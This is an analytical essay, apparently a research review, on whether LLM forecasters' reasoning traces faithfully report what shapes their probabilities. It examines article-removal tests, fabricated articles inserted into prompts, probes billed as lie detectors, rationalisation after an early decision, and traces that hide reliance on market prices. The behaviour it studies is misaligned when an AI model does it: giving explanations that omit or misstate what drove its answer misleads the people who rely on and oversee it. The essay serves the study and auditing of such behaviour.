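Lu and Zhang (*The Corroboration Illusion*, 2026) did measure this variation for another small forecaster, built on Qwen2.5-7B. They ran it twice on 500 yes-or-no questions without changing the evidence, and the forecasts moved by six points on average. Each forecast was the median of five responses at a temperature of 0.7, which should vary less than the average of three at a temperature of 1.0 that Sarfati and colleagues used. Some of the variation may have come from the search queries and article summaries, which this forecaster also writes. Still, the average difference between the two runs was larger than the threshold that Sarfati and colleagues used for a clear effect.

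If a shift is only noise, the article had no influence that the trace should have mentioned. Noise also tends to weaken correlations, so the correlation of 0.215 may understate how closely the reasoning follows the forecast.

The measure of forecast change can also miss a change of answer. The paper defines it by comparing the model's confidence in whatever answer it chose, without requiring the answers to match. Suppose the model names Svyrydenko with 50% confidence, but names a different politician with 50% confidence when one of the articles is removed. The answer has changed, but the measured change is zero. When the three responses to one prompt name different people, the average also mixes probabilities for different answers.

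Removing an article also shortens the prompt, which may change a forecast regardless of the article's content. Lu and Zhang's forecaster gave an average probability of 20% with no articles and 46% with three to five. When they added five articles written to be balanced, average forecasts rose by three to seven points across the three systems they tested. If Eternis-Forecaster responds to the amount of coverage in the same way, removing any article could lower its forecast, and the change would not correspond to a particular claim that should disappear from its reasoning trace. Replacing the article with an unrelated one of the same length would separate the effect of the prompt's length from that of the article's content.

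*DocTrace* (2026) used a comparable control in a different task, answering questions about long documents. Hiding the passages that the system's reasoning cited changed 82.8% of its previously correct answers, while hiding an equal number of uncited passages changed 9.6%, so the citations were a good guide to which passages influenced the answers. They were not a good guide in one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), which removes one source at a time from question-answering prompts. In that example, one of the cited sources had only a weak influence on the output, and seven uncited sources shifted it.

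### Similar wording can hide different reasoning

Text similarity is a crude measure of reasoning. Suppose one ceasefire trace concludes that the shelling makes a deal unlikely, and another that it makes a deal slightly less likely. The shelling counts for much less in the second trace. A trace can accurately report such a change in half a dozen words out of a thousand, which would barely affect the similarity score. Similarity can also fall when the reasoning stays the same. A model that summarises each article in turn will write one summary fewer when an article is missing, even if it gives the same reasons for its forecast.

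The researchers also recorded whether traces cited the removed article by name or title. That measure is more relevant to readers, but the 23% figure is based only on text similarity.

Using zero as the cutoff can also misclassify traces. If removing an article had no effect on the text, the difference in similarity would be random and come out above zero about half the time. For each unaffected trace among the 107, there could therefore be another that landed just above zero and was counted as changed. Some of the 107 may also have changed slightly but fallen below zero by chance. The true number of unaffected traces could be higher or lower than 107.

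When articles overlap, it is even harder to tell which one mattered. If the auditor removes one, another can supply the same information, as with the market price and the news. Or two articles may report the same talks, and the forecast may drop a little when only one is left, while the trace describes the talks in the same words. The test would count that as unreported influence, with some justification, since the trace didn't include the fact that the forecaster's confidence depended on having two reports. Sarfati and colleagues also ran prompts with no articles, which could help show how much the single removals miss, but the 23% covers only single removals.

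### Adding a false article

For the reverse test, the researchers added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to the prompt for each of the 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged whether each trace cited the article and whether the trace accepted, weighed or rejected it. Eternis-Forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. On 12 questions (2.5%), it adopted the evidence without mentioning the article in any of its three traces.

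For 135 of the questions, the prompt contained no articles until the false one was added, so the model had no other news. A model with only one article can hardly discuss the evidence without mentioning it, so the traces probably look more open than they would with more articles.

Larger models also tend to name a false article as their reason. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) put an invented news report at the top of a set of five passages and asked GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash for stock forecasts. Gemini 3.7 Flash, acting as judge, found that the rationale gave the invented event as the reason in 95% of the forecasts. The decision (up, down or no call) changed in 60%. Even if the decision changed in all of the remaining 5%, at most about 8.5% of the changed decisions would lack the event as a stated reason. These figures come from rationales, while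 Sarfati and colleagues examined traces.

Zhang and Stadie's controls show that most of these changes weren't noise. When the original forecast contradicted the invented report, adding the report reversed the forecast in 82% of cases, while rerunning the prompt without it reversed 17%. In a separate comparison, a genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions and the invented report changed 64%. But they examined rationales only for the invented reports, so their results don't show whether larger models acknowledge ordinary news as readily.

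Rationales cited the invented event less often when agents read more material alongside it. Zhang and Stadie followed a published description to rebuild the AIA Forecaster, a system in which ten agents search the news separately. Each agent read about 22 passages. The agents gave the invented event as their reason in 77% of forecasts, and 39% of their decisions changed. One article among many may be easier to leave out of a rationale, but it also has less effect on the forecast, and these percentages don't show which of these explains the lower citation rate.

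### Why 23% and 2.9% are not comparable

The 12 omissions are 2.9% of the 409 questions where Eternis-Forecaster adopted the false evidence. The rate for real articles was 23%, about eight times as high, but the two tests define both influence and omission differently.

| | Real article removed | False article added |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,303 removals on 354 questions | 489 questions |
| Counts as influence | Confidence moves by more than five points | Model adopts the false evidence |
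| Counts as unreported | Text changes no more than it does between reruns | None of three traces mentions the article |
| Unreported share | 107 of 460 (23%) | 12 of 409 (2.9%) |

The false article counts as reported if even one of three traces mentions it in passing. A real article can be named in every original trace and still count as unreported, if the traces written without it are similar enough overall. The omission rate for the false article is 3.8% when counted by single response rather than by set of three. To compare the two kinds of article fairly, an auditor would have to check, for both, whether a trace written with the article in the prompt mentions it.

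Models may still be more likely to leave real evidence out of their reasoning than false evidence. A false article written to support a particular answer tends to dominate the prompt or conflict with the other articles, and either makes the model more likely to discuss it. A real article often adds a little weight to what the others already report, and once it is removed, nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. The forecast may also be largely settled before the trace begins, as another experiment in the same paper suggests for a larger Eternis model, so an article could change the forecast without changing the trace.

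The difference would be consistent with the earlier puzzle study, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged nearly all the harmful hints and almost none of the helpful ones. But Sarfati and colleagues didn't test these explanations in either experiment.

### What a probe adds

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for the missing influence inside the model. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), to estimate the probability that a response's final answer is correct. The training used responses labelled right or wrong and did not alter the model. Given a randomly chosen right response and a randomly chosen wrong one, the probe scores the right one higher about 75% of the time.

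When the researchers added or removed an article, the probe's estimate tended to move with the model's stated probability. Across all 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two shifts had a correlation of 0.565, and their directions matched in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the text didn't, the directions matched 78.5% of the time, and the probe's estimate moved by an average of 6.5 points. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector" for unfaithful reasoning.

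That description is too strong. The probe and the model's stated confidence both estimate whether the answer is right, so they will tend to move together whatever the cause. The probe's output doesn't identify which article was responsible. The auditor knows that only from having removed the article, and can see that the forecast changed by comparing the two prompts' results, without the probe. A useful lie detector would have to detect an omission using a single forecast, with no altered prompt for comparison, and the experiment doesn't test that.

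Comparing the probe's correlation of 0.565 with the text's 0.215 is also misleading. The text figure covers only the removals, while the probe figure also includes the 489 false articles, which were often much more influential. Mixing weak and strong effects usually raises a correlation.

The probe also does not rule out noise. If a response happens to focus on reasons for confidence, both its stated probability and the probe's estimate from that response may rise, even if the article had no effect. Sarfati and colleagues also matched each unreported case with a reported one that had almost the same forecast shift. The probe's estimate moved by 6.5 points in the unreported cases and 8.8 in the reported ones, and they infer that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. The same gap could appear if chance caused a larger share of the shifts in the unreported cases.

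The result suggests that similar wording can accompany different internal states, which is a good reason not to rely on the text alone. It doesn't show that a particular article caused the difference. Even a probe trained to recognise that article would show only that the activations contain information about it. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to alter those activations and see whether the forecast changes.

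The companies behind the paper have a stake in its conclusions. Goodfire develops methods for reading models' internal workings, and on its page *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* it invites anyone training a model to get in touch. It benefits if probes are more reliable than written reasoning. Eternis makes the forecaster, and has little to gain from publicising gaps in its own model's explanations. Goodfire's AI agent platform, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers say they carefully reviewed the designs, scripts and findings.

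The numbers could still be right, but the 23% comes from one small model and from prompts that aren't public. Chandak and colleagues have released their data and a forecaster also built from Qwen3-8B. Other researchers could repeat the removals on that model, sampling more responses per prompt and measuring how often the forecast changes when the prompt stays the same.

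## Does the reasoning produce the probability, or come after it?

Sarfati and colleagues tested how much of a forecast is settled before the trace begins. Using forced answering, they made Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger relative of the 8B model, answer without writing any reasoning, then compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning freely.

### Answering with an empty trace

A reasoning model normally generates an opening marker, a reasoning trace, a closing marker and then an answer. In forced answering, the tester supplies the two markers with nothing between them, followed by the start of the answer. The model continues from there, so it has to give an answer and a probability immediately.

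The researchers drew ten forced and ten free responses to each question in three sets.

| Questions | News articles in the prompt | Forced answer matches the most common free answer | Correlation between forced and free confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 OpenForesight test questions | Usually | 67% | 0.90 |
| 491 Al Jazeera questions, late 2025 | Usually | 64% | 0.87 |
| 330 Al Jazeera questions, early 2026 | No | 56% | 0.78 |

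On the test questions, free reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly confirms and sharpens a forecast the model has already made from the prompt, concentrating probability on the leading candidate.

The forced answers were wrong on roughly 200 of the 302 questions, so the 4% amounts to about eight corrections. In most of the wrong cases, the right answer was not among the candidates the model rated likely. One question was about which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge, and its prompt contained no articles. If a model doesn't already associate such cases with Westminster Magistrates' Court, longer reasoning is unlikely to produce the name. So the correction rate is low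 partly because the model lacked evidence. Reasoning might matter more on yes-or-no questions, where no candidate can be missing, but the experiment didn't include any.

### What 67% agreement means

Answers vary between runs, so even two sets of free responses wouldn't agree on every question. If the free responses to a question name one politician 60% of the time and another 40%, two sets of ten would have the same most common answer only about 61% of the time. If most questions were like this, 67% agreement would be as high as anyone could expect, and reasoning might have changed nothing. But if two free sets agreed on 95% of questions, reasoning would have changed the answer on more than a quarter of all questions.

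Sarfati and colleagues don't report this comparison for the 32B model. For the 8B model, at most 66% of single responses matched a question's most common answer. Most common answers are steadier than single responses, but this figure still suggests that two free sets would also disagree fairly often. Their conclusion is therefore probably stronger than the 67% alone suggests.

The 0.90 correlation is less informative than it looks, because a model can recognise which questions are hard with or without a trace. Like the article-removal test, the comparison also ignores whether the answers match, and they differ on a third of the test questions.

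### An early answer can still have true reasons

Forced answering removes the written reasoning but leaves the articles in the prompt, and the model processes all of them before it generates its first word. A match therefore shows that the model could get from the articles to the answer without writing anything down. Agreement was lowest on the questions without articles, as expected if the early answer comes mainly from the news, although those questions also cover a later period.

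The order in which a model produces its probability and its reasons doesn't settle whether the reasons are true. Suppose the ceasefire model gives 52% when forced to answer before reasoning, and 52% again after a trace that cites the shelling. An auditor could remove the article about the shelling and force another answer without reasoning. If the forecast rises to 60%, the shelling was a cause of the lower number, and the trace correctly cites it even though the model gave 52% before writing the trace.

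Matching answers also don't prove that the trace had no effect, because the model might reach the same answer by two routes. Changing the trace is a more direct test. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) reports such a test on Time-R1, a model trained to reason before it predicts numerical series. The experimenters gave the model a trace from a different series, or reversed the conclusions in its own trace, such as changing a rising trend to a falling one. Both changes made the forecasts worse on all three datasets, as did training a version that wrote no reasoning. The content of the trace therefore influenced that model's forecasts. Predicting a numerical series is very different from predicting a ceasefire, though, and nobody seems to have run the same test on Eternis-Forecaster.

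In other experiments, the reasons do seem to follow the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model decides to call an external tool before or after reasoning about it. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any of its trace. Altering the activations in the direction associated with the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the trace often justified the new choice. Because the researchers changed the decision themselves, this is better evidence of rationalisation than matching answers, but deciding whether to call a tool is simpler than making a forecast.

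Probes alone can mislead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles in which the written reasoning discusses several candidate answers, and read the model's activations just before the reasoning first named a wrong one. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe trained to identify the final answer from the same activations was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance rate of 18.6%. A probe that seems to detect a settled decision may therefore be detecting preparation for the next word. The result isn't general, because the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate when they tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with a different type of probe. Forced answering avoids the ambiguity because the model gives an answer.

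Reasoning can also push a forecast further in the direction it already leaned. A rational forecaster who expects to end up at 70% should already say 70%, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the starting probability. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) test this by fitting the line Δ*b* = *β*₁*b* + *β*₀ + *ε*, where *b* is the model's initial belief, Δ*b* is its change during reasoning, and *ε* is the part the line doesn't explain. The slope *β*₁ is the score, and it should be zero. With a score of 0.1, a forecast that starts at 80% moves up by six points more, on average, than one that starts at 20%.

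He and colleagues found that models commonly moved towards their first belief, both on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and on paper reviews and disputed opinions. Higher scores for this tendency went with less accurate forecasts. However, a separate model inferred each belief from the text, and the first belief came from the start of the output. If a model has already settled on an answer but opens with a cautious summary, the later movement may only reveal a view it held from the beginning.

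### Stated confidence and the probe's estimate

Sarfati and colleagues also compared the probability that the 8B model states with a probe's estimate that the same answer is right. They measured calibration with expected calibration error. The auditor sorts *N* forecasts into bins by confidence, then calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of forecasts in bin *b*. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 40%, and 21 of these (35%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 90%, and 28 of these (70%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

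On 3,020 responses, the error was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. The difference came mostly from confident answers. Answers stated at about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a well-calibrated internal estimate that its stated confidence does not reflect.

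The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, while the stated confidence was left uncorrected. Anyone with the same labels could remove much of the error without looking inside the model, by replacing "93%" with 70% and "75%" with 44%. The probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since both methods gave the right answer the higher score about 76% of the time. In the paper's test on mathematics problems, a corrected version of the stated confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe for one of the two models, 0.125 against 0.143. The researchers don't report that comparison for forecasts.

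The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with no special training in forecasting, are more convincing. The probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probability, and the gap remained among responses that had not stated a probability partway through the trace. Recalibrating the stated probabilities can't improve their ranking, so the activations contained information about correctness that the stated probabilities left out.

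### When the number departs from the analysis

A model can also write a sound analysis and then give a probability that doesn't follow from it. Yang and colleagues used a language model to rate how well the forecasts in Prophet Arena followed from their reasoning. The ratings for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 0.30 points, compared with 0.12 for their choice of sources. The rating depends on how the judge reads the text, so it measures coherence rather than what caused the probability.

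FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, had people look for such mismatches. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's benchmark, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which contains 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. Agents search about 10,000 saved web pages per question, so they can't look up what happened later. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the four agents compared, at 0.131.

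Expert forecasters examined 130 of this agent's worst forecasts. About half were the least accurate overall, and the rest were those that fell furthest behind a stronger forecasting system built by FutureSearch. The second group was meant to limit hindsight bias, since the stronger system had done better without knowing the outcome. Liptay and colleagues also reran the agent and kept only errors that occurred both times. The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts to be high quality and found significant strategic reasoning errors in 24. In one type of error, the agent produced a great forecast and then retreated to a more conservative starting assumption, but Liptay and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 were of this type.

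The clearest case appears in a company blog post by Schwarz (2026), *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*. An AI agent had to estimate the probability that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. It found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many ballots as primaries. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, above the threshold, but then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast 25%. More than 2 million people voted, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.5625.

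An unstable ratio is a good reason to be less certain, but it doesn't by itself justify 25%. Turnout would pass 1.3 million if the ratio were above about 1.18. If 1.22 is the agent's median estimate, the chance of exceeding 1.18 is more than half, however wide the uncertainty. More uncertainty would only lower the forecast towards 50%. To reach 25%, the agent would need a reason to expect a lower ratio. For example, a hard-fought primary may draw in people who would otherwise have voted only in the general election, or turnout in earlier mayoral elections may have been well below 1.3 million. The part of the rationale that Schwarz quotes doesn't include such a reason.

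However, the agent was right that the ratio was unstable. The ratio turned out to be more than 1.8, so the calculated turnout was on the correct side of the threshold but off by over 600,000 ballots. Schwarz says the agent worked out the correct conclusion and then backed away from it, which slightly overstates how good the calculation was.

His other examples are weaker. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and its rationale described how this later happened, through a resolution sponsored by the United States. But a forecaster can describe how something might happen without thinking it likely. The same applies to the agent's 10% forecast of direct contact between the United States and Venezuela. In the fourth example, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value.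 The forecast and the analysis were both wrong, but they were consistent with each other. The agent devoted seven paragraphs to the case for a fall and one bullet point to the election result that prevented it.

Two cases in the paper show how evidence found during research can be lost before the final forecast. Asked whether Nigerian university lecturers would start a new strike of at least a week, the agent noted during its research that the union would meet again before deciding. Its final analysis omitted this condition, quoted the union president's threat that there would be "no going back", and gave a probability of 72%. No such strike took place. The other case concerned an environmental bill on which Brazil's lower house had repeatedly delayed a vote. The agent's first run missed that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, and gave 30%. A second run found information about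 the summit but gave only 35%. The bill passed. The summit may have had little influence on the second forecast, but the agent's forecasts on difficult questions varied by about eight points between runs, so the five-point difference is weak evidence either way.

Because the audit covered only bad forecasts, it can't show whether retreating from an analysis is usually a mistake. Suppose an agent's calculations point to 60% on ten questions and it states 25% on each. If three of the events happen, its average Brier score is 0.2125, better than the 0.30 it would have scored by stating 60%. An audit of its worst forecasts would find only those three, and each would look like excessive caution. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge they didn't examine forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. Schwarz calls his examples rare and suggests that the caution may be deliberate.

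Some mismatches between a forecast and its reasoning are obvious. In a separate analysis of whether forecasts are consistent with one another, FutureSearch had to change eight forecasts to match the values stated in their own reasoning. The New York case is harder to judge because the reported calculation gives a turnout, not a probability. This is one argument for structured reports that list a starting estimate and each adjustment to it.

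### When reasoning improves a forecast

Sarfati and colleagues also looked at which questions benefit from reasoning. They took the eight answers to which the 32B model gave the highest probability when forced to answer, with probabilities *p*ᵢ that sum to one, and measured their spread by the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. The entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability and 0.69 if two answers have half each. They divided the 302 test questions into thirds by entropy. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the lowest third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the highest third.

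Reasoning raised accuracy by four points in both the middle third and the high-spread third, although the researchers say it helps in the first and barely helps in the second. Each third has about 100 questions, so each gain amounts to about four questions, too few to show where reasoning helps most. The researchers also trained a simple rule to skip reasoning when the forced answer looked settled. It cut the generated text by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning. This result is only weakly reassuring, because skipping all reasoning on the test questions lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

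Larger models show a clearer pattern on exam questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with forced answers and probes. On easy questions that mostly require recall, probes could read the final answer from the activations long before a model monitoring the trace could identify it. On difficult, multi-step science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Traces backtracked almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change, so the backtracking was probably genuine.

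*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compares forecasting methods that are fixed formulas. No language model writes a trace in any of the reported experiments, so the study does not test whether reasoning produces the probability. One method estimates a probability from how often a data series rose over similar periods in the past. Another imitates a search agent by combining stored evidence according to set rules, and a third takes the median of five simple forecasters.

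The best method depended on where the question came from. On questions about conflict data, the historical method did better, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.154 for the five-forecaster method. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the five-forecaster method did better, with 0.017 against 0.021. Wang also built a rule that chooses a method for each question and updates as earlier questions resolve. Over 16 sets of questions, it averaged 0.1839, barely better than the 0.1841 from always using the historical method. These results support choosing the evidence to suit the question, but they don't show when a written trace improves a forecast.

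When an agent does its own research, its reasoning also affects which evidence it finds. The Opus 4.6 agent scored 0.131 when it searched for itself and 0.153 when Liptay and colleagues gave it research summaries and no search tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way. Forced answering on a finished prompt can't measure this effect, because someone has already chosen the articles. In the first Brazilian run, the agent made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and none about the climate summit, so its reasoning had led it to miss the most important fact before it stated a probability.

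## What happens when a market price, a crowd forecast or the answer itself reaches the model?

An agent that runs its own searches can also find information its testers meant to withhold, which researchers call leakage. If the ceasefire agent finds the market price, or a report written after the signing, its forecast may improve for a reason its rationale doesn't mention. A price the tester deliberately puts in the prompt isn't leakage, but the reader still needs to know how much of the forecast comes from it.

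### How other people's forecasts get in

Some of the crowd's forecasts are probably in the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on the forecasting site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Many people had bet on it since May 2023 and explained their reasoning. A model trained on such a page could learn the arguments along with the odds, and its rationale would then read like independent analysis. An auditor can't remove this influence by editing the prompt.

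A model can also see the market price in search results. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) sent queries about open Polymarket and Kalshi questions to four commercial search services every two days and stored the results. They later give forecasting models the stored results from a given date and nothing newer. The first batch opened on 14 September 2026 and covers 150 questions. Before the models see the results, a filter removes any that show the question's own market price. These make up 6.5% of all results, or three to four for each combination of question, date and search service. An agent with ordinary web access will therefore often see the price even if its prompt doesn't contain it.

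Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025, *AIA Forecaster*) block the websites of the largest prediction markets when they want to keep market prices from the model. This is a weaker safeguard, because a news article on another site can include the odds.

Other developers put the market price in the prompt themselves. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives his agent the price as an anchor for its forecasts on market questions. The three rival agents he compares it with also receive the price.

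Tao and colleagues hide the market price because a model could copy it. The market is also their benchmark, so a model that copied the price would match it without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues make the same objection to claims that models match human forecasters. Showing the price also makes differences between forecasting systems harder to see. Alur and colleagues found that giving the price to a model with no search tool closed about 42% of the gap between it and a model that could search.

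There is a reasonable case for showing the model the crowd's forecast. People on forecasting platforms can see it before they make their own, and they have an incentive to improve on it. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that ambitious benchmarks measure how much better a system forecasts than the crowd, and say that testers could then openly give the model past market data.

### Measuring how far the price pulls the forecast

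Let *s* be the model's own forecast when the auditor withholds the price, *m* the price, and *p* the forecast the model reports when it can see the price. The reported forecast can be written as a weighted average of the other two:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wm*, which gives *w* = (*p* − *s*)/(*m* − *s*).

A weight *w* of 0 means the price made no difference, and a weight of 1 means the model's forecast ended up at the price. In the ceasefire example, the reported forecast was 0.52 and the price was 0.60. If the model's forecasts average 0.30 without the price, then *w* = 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73, so the forecast moved almost three-quarters of the way from the model's own estimate to the market's.

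To obtain *s*, the auditor removes the price, including any mention of it in the articles, and averages the forecasts from many runs. If an article reports that traders put the chance of a ceasefire at 60%, deleting only the separate line with the price may leave the forecast at 52%. In that case *w* will be near zero even though the price is the main influence on the forecast.

The measurement is also unreliable when the model already nearly agrees with the market. With ten runs on each side, and forecasts that vary by six points between runs, the standard error of *w* in the ceasefire example is about 0.07. If *s* were 0.55 instead of 0.30, the standard error would be about 0.4, and the estimate would be useless. An auditor should measure *w* on questions where the model and the market clearly disagree, or combine results from many questions.

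The formula describes the size of the pull but doesn't show how it happened. Instead of averaging, the model may have read the news of the talks more hopefully because it had seen the 60%.

### When a heavy weight is right

A forecaster who gives the market a weight of 0.73 may be doing exactly what they should. The best weight depends on how accurate the two forecasts are and how much they differ. Let *B*ₛ be the average Brier score of the model's own forecasts, *B*ₘ that of the prices, and *D* the average squared difference between the two. For a fixed weight *w*, the combined forecast scores

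*B*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)*B*ₛ + *wB*ₘ − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

The last term is the benefit of combining forecasts that differ. The score is lowest at *w* = ½ + (*B*ₛ − *B*ₘ)/(2*D*). If this value is below 0, the best weight is 0, and if it is above 1, the best weight is 1. Two equally accurate forecasts should each get half the weight, and the market should get more as its accuracy advantage grows.

Alur and colleagues estimated such weights from outcomes. They built a set of 1,610 forecasting questions by taking 322 actively traded markets at five dates each. Their system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best combination gave the market a weight of 0.67 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.80) and scored 0.106, better than either alone. A weight of 0.73 falls within that interval, so it is about right for questions like these.

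ForecastGym's results favour the market more strongly. The average forecast of four models scored 0.219 at each question's last date, and the market scored 0.176. Weighting the two equally produced 0.189, and giving the market 80% produced 0.179. These scores imply a *D* of about 0.034, so the formula gives a best market weight above 1, which in practice means ignoring the models. A forecaster of this quality who gave the market a weight of 0.73 would score about 0.181, worse than the 0.176 from copying the price.

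On a second set of questions, Alur and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with a weight of 0.87 for their system and 0.14 for the market. This set had only 76 questions, drawn from the public benchmark ForecastBench, so the interval for the system's weight runs from 0.42 to 1. The market's low weight may also understate the value of the price. The forecasts in that regression scored 0.075, which matches the system's score when it could see the price, compared with 0.085 when it could not. If those forecasts were made with the price, the market had little left to add because the system had already used it.

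A reader can use these regression weights to combine a forecast with a price, but the weights don't measure how much the model itself relied on the price. Measuring that requires comparing forecasts the model made with and without the price.

### Models that see the price often do worse than the price

Three of the studies publish scores for both conditions. One of them, *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. The model received the previous call's transcript, recent news and the contract's price from a week before that next call. In one version, the prompt included the price as just another line of text. In another, it told the model to treat the price as a starting probability and update it with the evidence.

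In ForecastGym's trading mode, Gemini 3.8 Flash sees the market's quotes and its own position and can buy, hold or sell. The table gives Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price | Price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| Alur and colleagues, model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| Kim and colleagues, price as plain text | 0.199 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
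| Kim and colleagues, price as a starting probability | 0.199 | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| Tao and colleagues, trading mode | 0.228 | about 0.210 | about 0.200 |

Seeing the price improved the model's forecast in all five rows, but in four of them the model would have done better to copy the price. Alur and colleagues point out an earlier example in the original ForecastBench paper of 2024. The best forecasting system there received the market price in its prompt and scored 0.109 on the market questions, worse than the 0.096 scored by the price alone.

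Murphy's results look similar. He reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better. Copying the market price scored 81.5 on 200 market questions. Three models that received the price and could search the web scored between 78.9 and 80.4 when they kept no structured record of their beliefs. Murphy then had them keep a record of a running probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and open questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each gained more than four points on market questions, while GPT-5.4 lost slightly.

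Murphy doesn't know why the record helped two models and not the third. The spread between repeated forecasts fell by about two-thirds for the two Gemini models and rose slightly for GPT-5.4. The record may have kept the Gemini forecasts closer to the price, which would both reduce the spread and raise the score. Running the agents without the price and calculating *w* would test this. The final version of his agent scored 83.8 on the market questions, but its 2.3-point lead over copying the price wasn't statistically significant.

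Only Tao and colleagues directly report how much a model relies on the market price. They compared Gemini's forecasts with and without the price at 575 points and found that it kept about half of its disagreement with the market when it saw the price, which corresponds to a *w* of about 0.5. Gemini rarely copied the price outright. When its original forecast clearly differed from the price, it nearly always moved closer but stayed on the same side.

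The price's true effect on the forecasts may be somewhat smaller than measured. Each forecast in the replay comes from a single run, and a forecast far from the market price is partly the result of chance, so a second run would tend to be closer even if the model didn't see the price. The trading mode also changes the task, because a model may stay closer to the market price when it has to risk money on a disagreement.

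Kim and colleagues show that a change of wording can alter how a model uses the same number. Telling GPT-5.1 to start from the market price lowered its score from 0.167 to 0.147, although the model received no new information. When the resulting forecast and the price fell on different sides of 50%, the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of 70 cases. The model did better in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, though that is close to what chance would produce. Where the price was above 70%, the price did better in 13 of 14 cases. A sensible forecaster would therefore give more weight to a price far from 50% than to one near it, and a single average *w* doesn't show whether a model does this.

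They then mixed the model's forecast with the price again, giving the market a weight of 0.7. In their illustration, the market is at 45% and the model at 80%, so the mixture is 55.5%. Like the analyst's average in the earlier ceasefire example, this counts the price twice. The same mixture for the ceasefire forecast is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.576. Relative to the model's own forecast of 0.30, the total weight on the market is 0.92. The results narrowly justified using the price again, as the mixture scored 0.1392, slightly better than the market's 0.1402.

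### Anchoring and concealment

A high *w* doesn't show that a model is anchoring, which means being pulled towards a number further than its information value justifies. These four studies use genuine prices, which are usually worth following. A response to a false price doesn't prove anchoring either. If an auditor replaces the ceasefire market's 60% with 30% and the forecast falls, the price clearly influenced the forecast, but a model that trusts markets should lower its forecast if it has no reason to suspect the price is false.

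An obviously irrelevant number is a better test. The auditor could tell the model that the question's random file number is 30 in some runs and 90 in others. The file number should have no effect on the forecast, so any consistent movement towards it is anchoring. The result might not carry over to prices, because a model that ignores a file number may still give too much weight to a plausible forecast from a poor source.

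Whether a model conceals its reliance on a market price is a separate question from how much weight it gives the price and whether that weight is justified. The ceasefire model could be right to give the market a weight of 0.73, but its explanation would still conceal its main source if it mentioned only the talks and the shelling.

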